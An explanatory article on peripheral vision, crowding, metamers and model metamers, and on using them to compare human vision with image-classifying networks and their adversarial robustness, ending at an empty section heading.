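# Comparing human and machine vision with peripheral vision experiments

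## Peripheral vision, metamers and adversarial attack

Peripheral vision is what a person sees away from the point of gaze. It is worse than central vision, but it loses some kinds of information and keeps others. Vision scientists have studied this loss for more than a century, and some computer-vision researchers now use it to test artificial neural networks, programs that learn from labelled photographs to name what a picture shows. They show people images built from the information a network retains, and test networks on images reduced to what peripheral vision retains. Much of the interest comes from the fact that an attacker can make a network misidentify a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice. MIT News' *The benefits of peripheral vision for machines* gives the example of a network that recognises a car in the original photograph but confidently labels it a cake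 in the altered one.

### Visual angle and the visual field

Vision scientists measure size and position in degrees of visual angle, because the extent of an image on the retina depends on the angle an object takes up at the eye. A small near object can take up the same angle as a large distant one. An object of height $h$, centred on the line of sight at distance $d$, subtends

$$\theta = 2\arctan\left(\frac{h}{2d}\right)$$

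Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, sat people 50 cm from a screen 34 cm high. The screen therefore subtended 2 arctan(17/50), or about 37.6 degrees, and one degree near its middle covered about 9 mm. Their test images took up 256 of the screen's 1,440 pixel rows, which they converted in proportion to 6.67 degrees. (Angle is not quite proportional to length on a flat screen. The formula gives about 6.9 degrees for an image of that size in the middle.)

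Eccentricity is the angle between the point of gaze and a stimulus. The fovea, the region of sharp vision centred on eccentricity zero, has a standard diameter of about 5 degrees, but Strasburger (2020), in *Seven Myths on Crowding and Peripheral Vision*, warns that vision scientists often use "foveal" for only the very centre, about a degree across. Eye doctors use "periphery" only for eccentricities beyond 30 degrees, while most comparisons with networks use it for everything outside the fovea. The visual field extends to about 107 degrees on the side away from the nose, slightly behind the eye.

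### Acuity and crowding

Acuity, the ability to resolve fine detail, falls with eccentricity, but less than most people suppose. Strasburger thinks textbook pictures of a scene fading into blur exaggerate the fall. He estimates that the smallest resolvable gap grows by only 0.01 to 0.02 degrees for each degree of eccentricity. On the letter measurements he uses, a single letter 10 degrees from the point of gaze is legible at a little under half a degree high.

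A peripheral letter that is legible alone may become illegible when other letters are placed beside it. This is crowding, the failure to recognise a peripheral object because of other objects near it. Strasburger illustrates it with painted ducks. With gaze fixed on a cross, the viewer can tell which way a lone duck faces, but not when the same duck is among others, although its size and eccentricity have not changed. Blur cannot explain the difference, and enlarging the target does little to reduce crowding. In one experiment he cites, a fivefold change in target size changed the spacing at which crowding began by less than 15 per cent.

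What matters is distance. In 1970 Herman Bouma found that neighbouring letters, or flankers, interfere with a target when the empty space between them is less than about half the target's eccentricity:

$$d \approx 0.5\,\varphi$$

where $d$ is the critical distance and $\varphi$ the eccentricity. A letter at 10 degrees suffers from flankers within about 5 degrees of it. Critical distance thus grows roughly 30 times as fast as the smallest resolvable gap, though Strasburger concedes that the comparison sets a spacing against a size.

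Later data support Bouma's straight line better than his factor of one half. Kurzawski, Burchell and colleagues (2023), in *The Bouma law accounts for crowding in 50 observers*, measured crowding with rows of three letters or digits. A line with two fitted constants accounted for 82 per cent of the variance in log critical distance, and its slope was 0.23. Bouma had later lowered his own figure to 0.4. Part of the remaining gap comes from method, since laboratories differ in how many answers they offer and what score they count as success. After correcting for such differences, Kurzawski and colleagues get 0.35 from Bouma's original data and an average of 0.30 from five modern studies, including their own. For a letter at 10 degrees, three degrees is therefore a better estimate of the critical distance than five.

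The slope also depends on the observer and on where the flankers are. Flankers on the line through the target and the point of gaze interfere from almost twice as far away as flankers at right angles to that line. Crowding is worse above the point of gaze than below it, and the slope varied about twofold between observers. The slope also rises far from the fovea. Kurzawski and colleagues found that it roughly doubled between 5 and 30 degrees in the ten people they tested, so a rule fitted near the centre underestimates crowding further out.

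The rule has two other kinds of exception. First, the bare formula gives a critical distance of zero at the centre of gaze, but crowding also occurs there, over a few sixtieths of a degree at most. Second, the rule describes a target with only one or two flankers on an empty background. Strasburger reviews experiments in which adding more objects reduced or eliminated crowding, because the flankers grouped visually with the added objects instead of the target.

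Crowding may work differently in ordinary scenes, where objects group in many ways and the setting offers clues. An earlier experiment had found that people recognised peripheral objects better as more of the surrounding scene came into view. In *Investigating Visual Crowding of Objects in Complex Real-World Scenes*, Ringer, Coy and colleagues (2021) rendered living rooms with a target object about 12 degrees from the point of gaze and four objects at varying distances around it. They flashed each room for 80 milliseconds. The closer these objects were to the target, the worse people recognised it, so context does not remove crowding, though it may well reduce it.

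### Metamers

Crowding shows that the periphery loses information. To find out which information, researchers borrow a method from the study of colour. A full description of a light needs its intensity at every wavelength. The eye takes only three readings. Each of its three types of cone, the receptors for colour, adds up the light across all wavelengths, weighted by its own sensitivity:

$$R_i = \int I(\lambda)\,S_i(\lambda)\,d\lambda, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3$$

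Here $I$ is the light and $S_i$ is the sensitivity of cone type $i$. Very different lights can produce the same three numbers. For example, a single yellow wavelength and a suitable mixture of red and green look identical, because the cones respond to both in the same way and the brain has no other information to separate them. Physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart are called metamers. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) traces the observation that different lights can look identical to Isaac Newton. More than a century before physiologists found the three cone types, colour matches of this sort led to the theory that the eye measures light in three ways.

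The idea of metamers applies to any system $g$ that turns an input into a response. Two different images $x$ and $x'$ are metamers for $g$ when $g(x) = g(x')$. We can check this for a computer model by calculating both sides, but for a person we have to run an experiment. The result for a person holds only for a particular direction of gaze, since two photographs may be indistinguishable at 30 degrees from the center of gaze and plainly different when the observer looks straight at them.

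Researchers can use metamers to test whether a model of vision discards the same information as human vision. They synthesise an image that gets the same response from the model as a photograph, then show people both. If people see a difference, the model has discarded something that human vision keeps. If they see none, the model may still keep more than human vision does. A model that discards nothing, for example, has no metamers except exact copies, and nobody can tell those apart. A match is therefore informative only when the two images differ a good deal physically. Broderick and colleagues also point out that, for colour, knowing which stimuli match doesn't predict how different the others will look.

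### Forced choice and psychometric functions

Asking people whether two images look the same works badly because cautious and bold observers will answer differently on the same evidence. Experimenters therefore use forced choice, in which the observer must pick from a fixed set of answers, only one of which is correct. In a two-alternative task, guessing is right half the time. In an oddity task, the observer sees three images, two of them the same, and picks the odd one out, so guessing is right a third of the time. Ringer and colleagues offered 15 object names, so guessing would be right about 7 per cent of the time. A score of 50 per cent is therefore no better than chance in the two-alternative task but above chance in the other two.

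A psychometric function is the curve of accuracy against whatever the experimenter varies. Kurzawski and colleagues, who varied letter spacing, use a common form:

$$P(S) = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\left(1 - e^{-10^{\beta(S-\Sigma)}}\right)$$

$P$ is the proportion correct at log spacing $S$, $\gamma$ is the chance level, $\Sigma$ sets the log spacing at which the curve rises, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it rises. To compare tasks with different chance levels, they rescale the score to $(P-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect score. On that scale, 75 per cent correct becomes 0.50 with two possible answers and 0.72 with nine.

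Accuracy usually falls as eccentricity increases, from near-perfect close to the point of gaze towards chance further out. Where it reaches chance, the images are metamers for that observer at that eccentricity. However, someone who guesses on 100 two-choice trials can easily score between 40 and 60, so "at chance" means only that the experiment detected no ability to tell the images apart.

The eccentricity on the axis is also correct only if observers look where they were told to. Kurzawski and colleagues measured an average slope of 0.12 for crowding 5 degrees to the left and right when they didn't monitor gaze, and 0.20 when an eye tracker delayed each trial until the observer was looking at the central mark. They attribute the difference to peeking. Flashing the image too briefly for an eye movement keeps observers from looking over at the target after it appears, but not from looking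 there beforehand.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classification network turns an image $x$ into scores for a list of labels. A loss function $L$ measures how far those scores are from the correct label $y$, and training adjusts the network's internal weights, written $\theta$, to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. In the standard formulation, which Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, also use, the attacker looks for the perturbation

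$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network, and $x+\delta^{*}$ is the adversarial example. An attacker with access to the weights can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, take a small step, and repeat, trimming any change that goes over the limit.

That limit, $\epsilon$, keeps the change small. Image files normally store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers write $\epsilon$ as a fraction of that range. The most common measure of the perturbation, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, applies the limit to each value separately. With $\epsilon$ = 4/255, for example, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 116 to 124. (The $\ell_2$ norm limits the perturbation as a whole, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change.) Hoak and colleagues attack at 0.25/255,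 0.5/255 and 1/255. The first two limits are smaller than the steps an ordinary image file can store. Such small changes can still matter because the attacker chooses a direction for every value, and a colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 of them.

Robust accuracy is the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack. It means little without $\epsilon$ and the name of the attack. Hoak and colleagues use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

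The best-known defence is adversarial training: attack the network's training images, supply the correct labels, and train on the result. Aleksander Madry and colleagues put this as a single problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted perturbation of each image, and the outer part chooses weights that keep the average loss on those perturbed images low. In practice, researchers don't solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. They approximate it with a strong attack, which they have to run again at every training step, so the method takes a lot of computation. Researchers call a network trained this way robust and an ordinarily trained one standard. A robust network is trained against only one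 class of perturbation up to one size, so a different kind of attack may still succeed.

### The question that joined the two fields

People barely notice the perturbations that defeat standard networks, although Harrington and Deza cite one exception in which adversarial images also misled people who had very little time to look. People also discard much of the detail in their peripheral vision, and the leading models of that loss replace exact detail with averages over patches of the visual field. A visual system that already ignores so many differences between images might also ignore adversarial perturbations. Harrington and Deza also noted that images synthesised to match a robust network's responses look scrambled in much the same way as images from models of peripheral vision. They asked whether robust networks might be robust because they encode objects somewhat as human peripheral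 vision does.

Peripheral loss alone doesn't explain why people resist these perturbations when looking straight at a picture, since the loss doesn't apply there. But the eyes keep moving, so the same object falls sometimes on the fovea and sometimes outside it. Harrington and Deza conjecture that learning to recognise the object in both places may teach the visual system what to ignore.

Their question runs together three claims that need different evidence.

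One possibility is that a network shares human failures, losing the distinctions that people lose or missing the objects that people miss. Experimenters can test this by comparing performance curves. Harrington and Deza did so by measuring how people's ability to detect the synthesised images declines with eccentricity.

Another claim is that peripheral-style processing causes robustness. Matching curves cannot establish this, because adversarial training and the human periphery might discard similar detail for unrelated reasons. Testing it requires building the processing into a network, changing as little else as possible, and attacking the network. Thomas Wallis, a perception researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt who took no part in the study, told MIT News that the proposed link was an intriguing hypothesis that deserved further investigation.

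The last is that more human-like networks tend to withstand attack better. Hoak and colleagues looked for this correlation across 118 networks. Adversarial training, for instance, could produce it by raising both scores, without any causal link between them. Peripheral processing could also protect a network without the correlation appearing, because most measures of human-likeness don't assess peripheral processing.

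## How models of peripheral vision are built and tested on people

In 1976, Jerome Lettvin remarked that a word seen out of the corner of the eye seems to have only a "statistical" existence, as if it had lost the spatial order that gives it a shape (quoted in Brown, DuTell and colleagues, 2021, *Efficient Dataflow Modeling of Peripheral Encoding in the Human Visual System*). The leading models of peripheral vision turn this idea into a calculation that describes each patch of the visual field by averages and correlations of its features, called summary statistics, and discards each feature's position within the patch. Because the calculation works on any photograph, researchers can use it to synthesise metamers for the model and test them on people.

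### From a photograph to its statistics

The calculation begins with filters. Each filter responds to edges and stripes of one orientation and one size, much as neurons do in V1, the first area of the cortex that handles vision. The filters come in pairs, offset from each other by a quarter of a cycle. If a pair's responses at some pixel are $a$ and $b$, the energy

$$E = a^2 + b^2$$

measures how much contrast of that orientation and size there is around the pixel, whichever side of the edge is lighter.

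Most models then compute a set of statistics that Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli published in 2000 for synthesising textures. These statistics describe the distribution of brightness, the strength of each filter's response, and the correlations between responses at different orientations, sizes and positions. The correlations capture much of the image's structure. For example, a patch probably contains corners or a grid if horizontal and vertical filters respond together, and its edges are probably sharp if fine and coarse filters respond together. Brown and colleagues count between 700 and 1,000 statistics in the usual models for grey images.

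The model averages each feature over a pooling region:

$$m_k(r) = \sum_x w_r(x)\, f_k(x)$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ at pixel $x$ (for a correlation, roughly the product of two filter responses), and the weights $w_r$ fade smoothly towards the edge of region $r$. If a vertical line shifts a little inside the region, the average vertical energy barely changes, so the model loses the line's exact position. But neighbouring regions overlap, and a large shift would change their averages too, so the model keeps the coarse layout of the picture.

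Region size depends on eccentricity:

$$D = s\,\varphi$$

$D$ is the diameter of the region, $\varphi$ is its eccentricity, and $s$ is a constant called the scaling. At a scaling of 0.5, a region 10 degrees from the point of gaze is 5 degrees wide, and one at 20 degrees is 10 degrees wide. Most of these models make the regions about twice as long along the line from the point of gaze as across it, which roughly matches the shape of the zone in which flankers crowd a target. Very close to the point of gaze, a region would be smaller than a pixel, so the software copies the original image there.

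On this account, crowding happens because several objects fall into one region, and the region's statistics don't preserve which feature belongs to which object. Freeman and Simoncelli (2010) reported in a conference abstract that when they synthesised images from groups of letters that crowd one another, the letters came out jumbled and unidentifiable.

### Synthesising a matching image

To make an image with the same statistics as a photograph $x$, the program usually starts from white noise, in which every pixel has a random value. It computes the noise image's statistics, measures how far they are from the photograph's, works out which change to each pixel would reduce the gap, and makes a small change in that direction. It repeats this thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for

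$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \|M(x) - M(x')\|^2$$

where $M$ stands for all the pooled statistics. This is nearly the reverse of training a neural network, since synthesis adjusts the image and leaves the model alone.

Starting from different noise gives a different final image, because many images share the same statistics. The match is never exact. The program stops when further steps bring little improvement, and for some photographs a noticeable error remains.

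The calculation is slow. Brown and colleagues put the usual time at about 6 hours for a grey image 512 pixels square, so 400 images would take 100 days on one machine. Smaller regions make it slower because there are more of them. At a scaling of 0.01, Broderick and colleagues needed 14 days for one large image, even though they matched only average brightness. This is why some of the experiments below use so few pictures. Brown and colleagues rewrote the procedure for graphics processors, dropped some of the statistics and added others. They then synthesised 400 full-colour images in 23 hours, or about three and a half minutes each.

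### Three versions of the model

*Metamers of the ventral stream* (Freeman and Simoncelli, 2011) related the calculation to the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas in the brain that underlies object recognition. Each neuron there responds only to a limited part of the visual field, its receptive field, and receptive fields widen with eccentricity. They widen faster in V2, the area after V1, than in V1, so each area has its own ratio of receptive-field width to eccentricity, or scaling. If people stop noticing the model's distortions at a particular scaling, that scaling may indicate which visual area discards the information.

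Ruth Rosenholtz and her colleagues developed the Texture Tiling Model (TTM) at about the same time. It uses the same kind of statistics as Freeman and Simoncelli's model, in overlapping regions that grow with eccentricity, and Fridman, Reimer and colleagues (2017) treat the two models as closely related in *SideEye*. The models handle colour differently, but they differ more in how researchers have tested them. Freeman and Simoncelli asked whether people could tell synthesised images apart, while Rosenholtz and her colleagues mostly asked whether a synthesised image keeps enough information to do a task.

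In the usual test of TTM, people look straight at synthesised images and try to do some task with them. Other trials use the real display, seen in the periphery. If the tasks that are hard with the synthesised images are also hard in the periphery, the model has kept roughly the right information. Brown and colleagues describe a simple case, in which Keshvari and Wijntjes (2016) asked people to identify materials such as fabric, stone and water. People saw either an original patch 2 degrees wide at the point of gaze, a patch synthesised from its statistics at the point of gaze, or an original patch at 10 degrees. Performance with the synthesised patches predicted performance in the periphery, but not performance with the originals at the point of gaze. (This experiment pooled the statistics over the whole patch, so it tested the statistics and not TTM's regions.)

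Some of the best evidence for TTM comes from visual search. People find a Q among Os more easily than an O among Qs, although the two letters differ by the same amount. According to TTM, the eyes are guided by the difference in statistics between a patch of peripheral vision that contains the target and a patch that contains only the other items. That difference may be clear in one search and very small in the other. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which the model predicted which searches people find easy or hard. They also cite a test by Ehinger and Rosenholtz (2016), who synthesised 400 scenes with the model, which took a computer cluster a week. The images kept enough information to predict how easily people identify the kind of place, an upcoming turn in the road, or the presence of an animal or a stop sign.

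Synthesising a TTM image took Fridman and colleagues 4.2 hours on average. They trained a neural network on 1,000 photographs and their TTM versions, and it then produced similar images in 0.7 seconds. For each of 1,000 new photographs, the statistics of the network's image differed from those of the TTM image by less than 8 per cent on average, so the network imitated TTM well. They did not test the fast images on people.

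Bria Long and colleagues introduced texforms in 2018 to create images of objects that people could not name but that kept the curves and textures of the originals. Texforms come from the Freeman–Simoncelli model, modified to place the assumed point of gaze outside the picture. No part of the object then falls in the sharp central region, so the whole object is scrambled, but its coarse layout and local texture remain. Harrington and Deza, who used texforms as a control for their network images, report that synthesis usually took about a day, which later software cut to minutes.

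A texform is a fixed image that an experimenter can show at any eccentricity, though it isn't meant to be indistinguishable from its original at any of them. By contrast, an ordinary image from the Freeman–Simoncelli model or TTM is correct for only one point of gaze, and the distortions near its edges are obvious to anyone who looks directly at them.

### Critical scaling

Any of these models can produce an image that people cannot tell from the original, because the synthesised image becomes a copy when the regions are small enough. The useful measure is therefore the critical scaling, the largest scaling at which people still see no difference. A larger critical scaling means the model can discard more information without anyone noticing.

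Experimenters estimate it by synthesising images at several scalings and fitting a curve to people's scores. Broderick and colleagues use a form that Freeman and Simoncelli introduced:

$$d'(s) = \begin{cases} \alpha\left(1 - \dfrac{s_c^2}{s^2}\right) & s > s_c \\ 0 & s \le s_c \end{cases}$$

Here $d'$ measures how different two images appear to the observer, relative to the noise in the observer's perception, and $s_c$ is the critical scaling. The observer is guessing when the scaling is below $s_c$. As the scaling increases beyond $s_c$, $d'$ rises towards a ceiling $\alpha$, reaching three quarters of $\alpha$ at $2s_c$. The model predicts only $s_c$. The ceiling depends on the image, how long it is shown and how familiar the observer is with the distortions.

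A further condition follows from the claim that the visual system pools over the same regions whatever the picture. If that is so, the model must fool people with every picture, not just with the average one. The critical scaling of the visual system can then be no larger than the lowest value for any single image:

$$s_{\text{system}} = \min_I \, s_{\text{crit}}(I)$$

### Why two synthesised images make a weak test

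An experimenter can ask people to compare a synthesised image either with the original or with another synthesised image that started from different noise. If the model discards exactly what people discard, the original and all its matches should look alike, so people should become unable to tell the images apart at the same scaling in both comparisons. In practice, a model passes the test much more easily when both images are synthesised.

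Two synthesized images are harder to tell apart than a synthesized image and the original. For example, people find it hard to distinguish two white noise images that have the average brightness and contrast of a street scene, but nobody would confuse either with the street. The same thing happens in milder form with every model here. Synthesis removes the structure that the model doesn't describe, so both images lack the long edges and clear outlines that would distinguish an original from a synthesized image. The observer has to remember one pattern of distortion and compare it with another.

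Broderick and colleagues measured how much the choice of comparison matters, using a model that pools only energy and brightness, with 25 numbers in each region. Its critical scaling was 0.065 when people compared synthesised images with originals and 0.25 when they compared synthesised images with each other. At 0.25 the model describes a picture with only 2.6 per cent as many numbers as the picture has pixels, while at 0.065 it needs 34.7 per cent. (Both figures are probably too high, because overlapping regions repeat information.) Testing only synthesised images against each other would therefore make the model appear to compress pictures more than ten times as much as it can without people noticing.

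The image that synthesis starts from also affects critical scaling. One observer, Broderick himself, also compared images whose synthesis had started from unrelated photographs. Traces of those photographs remained in the periphery, such as the lines between tiles or a run of power cables, and he could use them to tell the images apart. Critical scaling fell to 0.114 when he compared two synthesised images, but hardly changed when he compared a synthesised image with the original. Starting from white noise evidently produces only a narrow range of the possible matches, which look more like each other than like the original.

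### From Freeman and Simoncelli to the oddity task

Freeman and Simoncelli used the weaker comparison, in which observers saw two synthesised images, then one of them again, and said which of the two it was. The images were synthesised from four photographs, which the observers never saw. The critical scaling was about 0.5, which matched the growth of receptive fields in V2 and resembled Bouma's original factor of one half. Many researchers took this as a link between V2, crowding and what people experience in the periphery. The resemblance to Bouma's factor is loose, however, because the scaling describes the width of a region, while Bouma's factor describes the distance between two objects. Later measurements have also lowered Bouma's factor.

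The abstract *Metamers of the ventral stream revisited* argues that this task relied heavily on working memory, and that a strong test should check whether the synthesised image matches a real scene. Wallis, Bethge and Wichmann (2016), in *Testing models of peripheral encoding using metamerism in an oddity paradigm*, included original images in the comparison. Their observers picked the odd one out of three images, and could easily tell photographs from textures synthesised with the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics, even in the periphery. This result did not show whether the Freeman–Simoncelli model would also fail, because its overlapping regions constrain an image much more tightly.

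In *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) tested that model directly. They chose ten photographs they called scene-like, with faces, text, buildings or long edges, and ten they called texture-like, with large areas of grass, leaves, gravel or fur. Eight observers, two of them authors, looked at the middle of a grey picture that extended almost 13 degrees from there. Each trial showed three pictures, one of them different, for 200 milliseconds each with one-second gaps. An eye tracker ended the trial if the observer's gaze strayed more than 1.5 degrees.

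At a scaling of about 0.5, every observer told originals from synthesised images well above the chance level of one in three. The critical scaling was 0.36 for texture-like pictures (95 per cent interval 0.29 to 0.43) and 0.22 for scene-like pictures (0.18 to 0.27). The scene-like estimate may still be too high. It comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data, because the smallest scaling at which Wallis and colleagues could synthesise images was 0.25, at about 35 hours an image. Even at 0.25, people easily spotted the synthesised versions of two pictures. A single scaling rule that works for every picture would need regions no larger than V1 receptive fields.

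Synthesis also worked less well for the scene-like pictures, leaving larger errors in the statistics. When Wallis and colleagues removed the four worst cases, the remaining scene-like pictures had a critical scaling of 0.24, still well below 0.36. Poor synthesis therefore explains little of the difference.

Wallis and colleagues had sorted the pictures partly by how hard people found them in a pilot study, which makes the comparison somewhat circular. A second experiment avoided this problem. One author went through 1,003 photographs and marked a scene-like or texture-like spot about 6 degrees from the centre in 389 of them. Five other people agreed with 89 per cent of these labels on average. The team then replaced a disc around each spot with synthesised texture, and four observers said which of two pictures contained the change. In texture-like spots, their accuracy stayed close to the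 50 per cent expected from guessing, even when the disc was almost 5 degrees in radius and nearly touched the point of gaze. In scene-like spots, they readily saw all but the smallest discs.

The content of the original image matters, which it should not if peripheral vision turned everything into texture. Wallis and colleagues therefore suspect that the visual system first groups parts of the image into objects and surfaces, which a model with fixed regions cannot do. Brown and colleagues suggest instead that the regions may be right but the list of statistics incomplete, which the 2019 results do not exclude. Wallis and colleagues found that pictures with more junctions, the points where edges meet, tended to have lower critical scalings (the correlation was −0.54 for T-junctions and −0.63 for L-junctions). Brown and colleagues found that adding statistics for places where lines end or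 bend made synthesised images visibly better. Statistics for junctions might be among those missing, though the correlations come from only 20 pictures and an unplanned analysis.

Wallis and colleagues tried one replacement for the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics, features from VGG-19, a neural network trained to classify photographs, and it did not help. People could still tell the synthesised images from the originals, more easily for scenes than for textures. Brown and colleagues used a shorter list that left out most of the original statistics, and people could still tell some synthesised textures from the originals. How easily they could tell did not seem to depend on the error left by synthesis.

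For some texture tasks, however, models with large regions fit human performance better than models with small ones. *Opposing effects of selectivity and invariance in peripheral vision* (Ziemba and Simoncelli, 2021) compared how well people can tell apart two kinds of texture in the periphery with how well they can tell apart two samples of the same kind. Larger patches made it easier to distinguish the kinds but harder to distinguish the samples. A model with V2-sized regions reproduced this reversal, and one with regions the size of receptive fields in V4, a later area, did even better. A model with V1-sized regions could not reproduce it at any level of noise.

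### Luminance, energy and the question of blur

Broderick and colleagues returned to simpler features and left out the Portilla–Simoncelli correlations. Their luminance model keeps only the average brightness in each region, and their energy model adds the average energy at four orientations and six sizes.

Eight observers, including one author, viewed 20 grey photographs on a screen that covered 53.6 by 42.2 degrees, about twice the width that Wallis and colleagues used. A grey bar divided the picture down the middle. The picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, disappeared for half a second, and came back for another 200 milliseconds with one half changed. Observers said which half had changed, and each completed 12,960 trials over nine sessions.

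When people compared a synthesised image with the original photograph, the critical scaling was 0.017 for the luminance model and 0.065 for the energy model. At 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, these scalings give regions about 0.17 and 0.65 degrees wide. Broderick and colleagues could not estimate a critical scaling for comparisons between two synthesised images from the luminance model. Only one author attempted that task, and he performed at chance at every scaling, including one where either image was easy to tell from the photograph.

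| Experiment | Statistics in each region | Critical scaling, original against synthesised | Critical scaling, two synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and Simoncelli | Texture | Not tested | About 0.5 |
| Wallis and colleagues, scene-like | Texture | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Wallis and colleagues, texture-like | Texture | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Broderick and colleagues | Energy and luminance | 0.065 | 0.25 |
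| Broderick and colleagues | Luminance only | 0.017 | Not measurable |

Blur accounts for only a small part of what people lose in peripheral vision. A blurred photograph can match the original in the luminance model, because averaging brightness removes fine detail. The model's critical scaling of 0.017 also falls within Strasburger's range of 0.01 to 0.02 for how fast the smallest resolvable gap grows with eccentricity, though a region's width and a gap are different measures. If blur were the only loss, people should notice when light moves around within regions much wider than those at the critical scaling. But they miss such changes in regions nearly four times as wide when the energy matches, and in still wider regions when the texture statistics match.

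Brown and colleagues reach the same conclusion with letters. Blurring a display enough to make a G between a K and a P hard to read also makes a lone G hard to read. And when a viewer looks directly at the blurred letters, the K and P still don't interfere with the G.

Broderick and colleagues did not track their observers' eyes. A reviewer argued that experiments of this kind generally need eye tracking, and that the article should have listed its absence as a limitation. If observers looked to one side before a trial, the measured critical scalings would be too small. Broderick and colleagues reply that the observers were well practiced at holding their gaze, that the displays were too brief to explore, and that the conclusions depend on the order of the values, not their exact size. The gaps between 0.017, 0.065 and 0.25 are large enough to make that reply convincing for the order, but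 the exact values are less certain.

They also disagree with Wallis and colleagues about image content. In their data the critical scaling hardly varied from picture to picture, although the ceiling on observers' accuracy did. For a photograph of a llama, whose coat looks much the same after scrambling, observers never got above 60 per cent correct in the energy task, even with very large regions. Both results could be right, because the two experiments used different statistics, and critical scaling may depend more on the picture for texture statistics than for energy.

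### What the models offer as a yardstick for networks

The models are more dependable for generating test images than for describing what people see. An experimenter can give a person and a network the same synthesised image and ask them the same question. Both have the same information, so the comparison holds even if the model of the periphery is partly wrong. Work on search, scenes and materials gives some reason to expect that the synthesised images people find hard correspond to scenes they find hard in the periphery.

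It is riskier to give the images only to the network and treat its score as a measure of what a machine can do with human peripheral information. At a scaling of 0.5, people can still tell the synthesised images from the originals, so synthesis has removed information that human vision keeps. A network that misses an object in such an image may lack a clue that a person would have had. The problem is worst for outlines, faces and text, and most photographs used to test networks show objects rather than textures such as gravel or fur. Shrinking the regions would reduce the problem, but the images would then be so close to the originals that experimenters would learn little about peripheral vision from a network's score. They therefore need to measure people on the same task.

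A model that reproduces how a scene looks should also keep the information people need to perform tasks in it. But as Wallis and colleagues point out, a model can predict task performance well and still produce images that look wrong. TTM's success at predicting search performance therefore doesn't show that its images are metamers. Similarly, a network can make the same mistakes as people without matching how the periphery looks to them.

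## Images matched to the features of a neural network

The method that adjusts noise to match a photograph's texture statistics can also match the responses inside a neural network. A classification network computes its label scores in stages. Each stage produces a set of numbers, called activations, from the activations of the previous stage. An experimenter picks a stage, records its activations for a photograph, and adjusts a noise image until it produces almost the same activations. Computer scientists call this feature inversion, and the resulting image is a model metamer.

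### From activations back to an image

If $A(x)$ stands for all the activations that a photograph $x$ produces at the chosen stage, the program looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \frac{\|A(x') - A(x)\|}{\|A(x)\|}$$

To match an image to a network's features, the optimizer changes the pixels in many small steps, as with texture statistics, and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used 24,000 steps for each image and halved the maximum step length after every 3,000.

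Many images solve this problem about equally well. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, while one of the last stages of ResNet-50, a widely used network, has only 2,048 activations. The network has to discard information because it must give the same label to a dog on the left of the picture and a dog on the right. Most stages also replace negative numbers with zero, which erases how negative they were. Later stages cannot recover what earlier ones have lost, so an image that matches the photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, including the final label, although it may differ at earlier ones.

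A search that starts from noise can end at any of these images. If people can't name the object in the resulting image, the network has discarded information they use to name objects.

This test is more lenient than the one for models of peripheral vision, in which people must fail to see any difference between two images. Feather and colleagues argue that a person comparing two images can use any difference, including ones unrelated to what the object is, and that training a network only to name objects does not require it to preserve those differences. The researchers therefore asked only whether people put the synthesised image in the same category as the photograph.

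### What people could recognise

In *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), Feather, Durango and colleagues had already found that people recognised metamers from the early layers of image and sound networks but not from the deepest layers. The 2023 study covered many more networks and tested several explanations for why people failed to recognise the metamers from the deepest layers.

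The study began with five standard vision networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and later added five trained on larger datasets. Three of the first five ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting the responses of neurons in the visual system. The photographs came from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle, chair and truck, with 25 in each. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds and a patch of noise for another 300, then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25 per cent of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, either the original or a metamer from a single stage, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original.

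For all ten networks, people's recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance at the last stages. The networks still gave these images the same labels they had given the original photographs. Early-stage metamers were easy to recognise, but they also looked much like the originals because those stages discard little information. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and Feather and colleagues found no consistent pattern in people's answers to them.

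An image might also look wrong because the search for a match had stopped too soon. Feather and colleagues therefore compared each match with a million pairs of unrelated images or sounds. They kept a metamer only if its activations resembled the original's more closely than those of the random pairs resembled each other, and only if the network gave it the same label as the original. The correlation between the metamer's activations and the original's was typically close to 1, and the small differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised.

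Training with human-supplied labels was not the cause either. Networks that learned without labels, by treating different crops of the same photograph as alike, also had late-stage metamers that people mostly couldn't recognise. The known tendency of networks to rely on texture more than shape did not explain the result. Training on photographs repainted in different styles weakens that tendency, but it did not make the metamers easier to recognise. Adding a preference for smooth images to the search made them somewhat easier to recognise, but this defeats the purpose of the test because it adds knowledge about natural images that the network itself may lack.

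### What adversarial training changed

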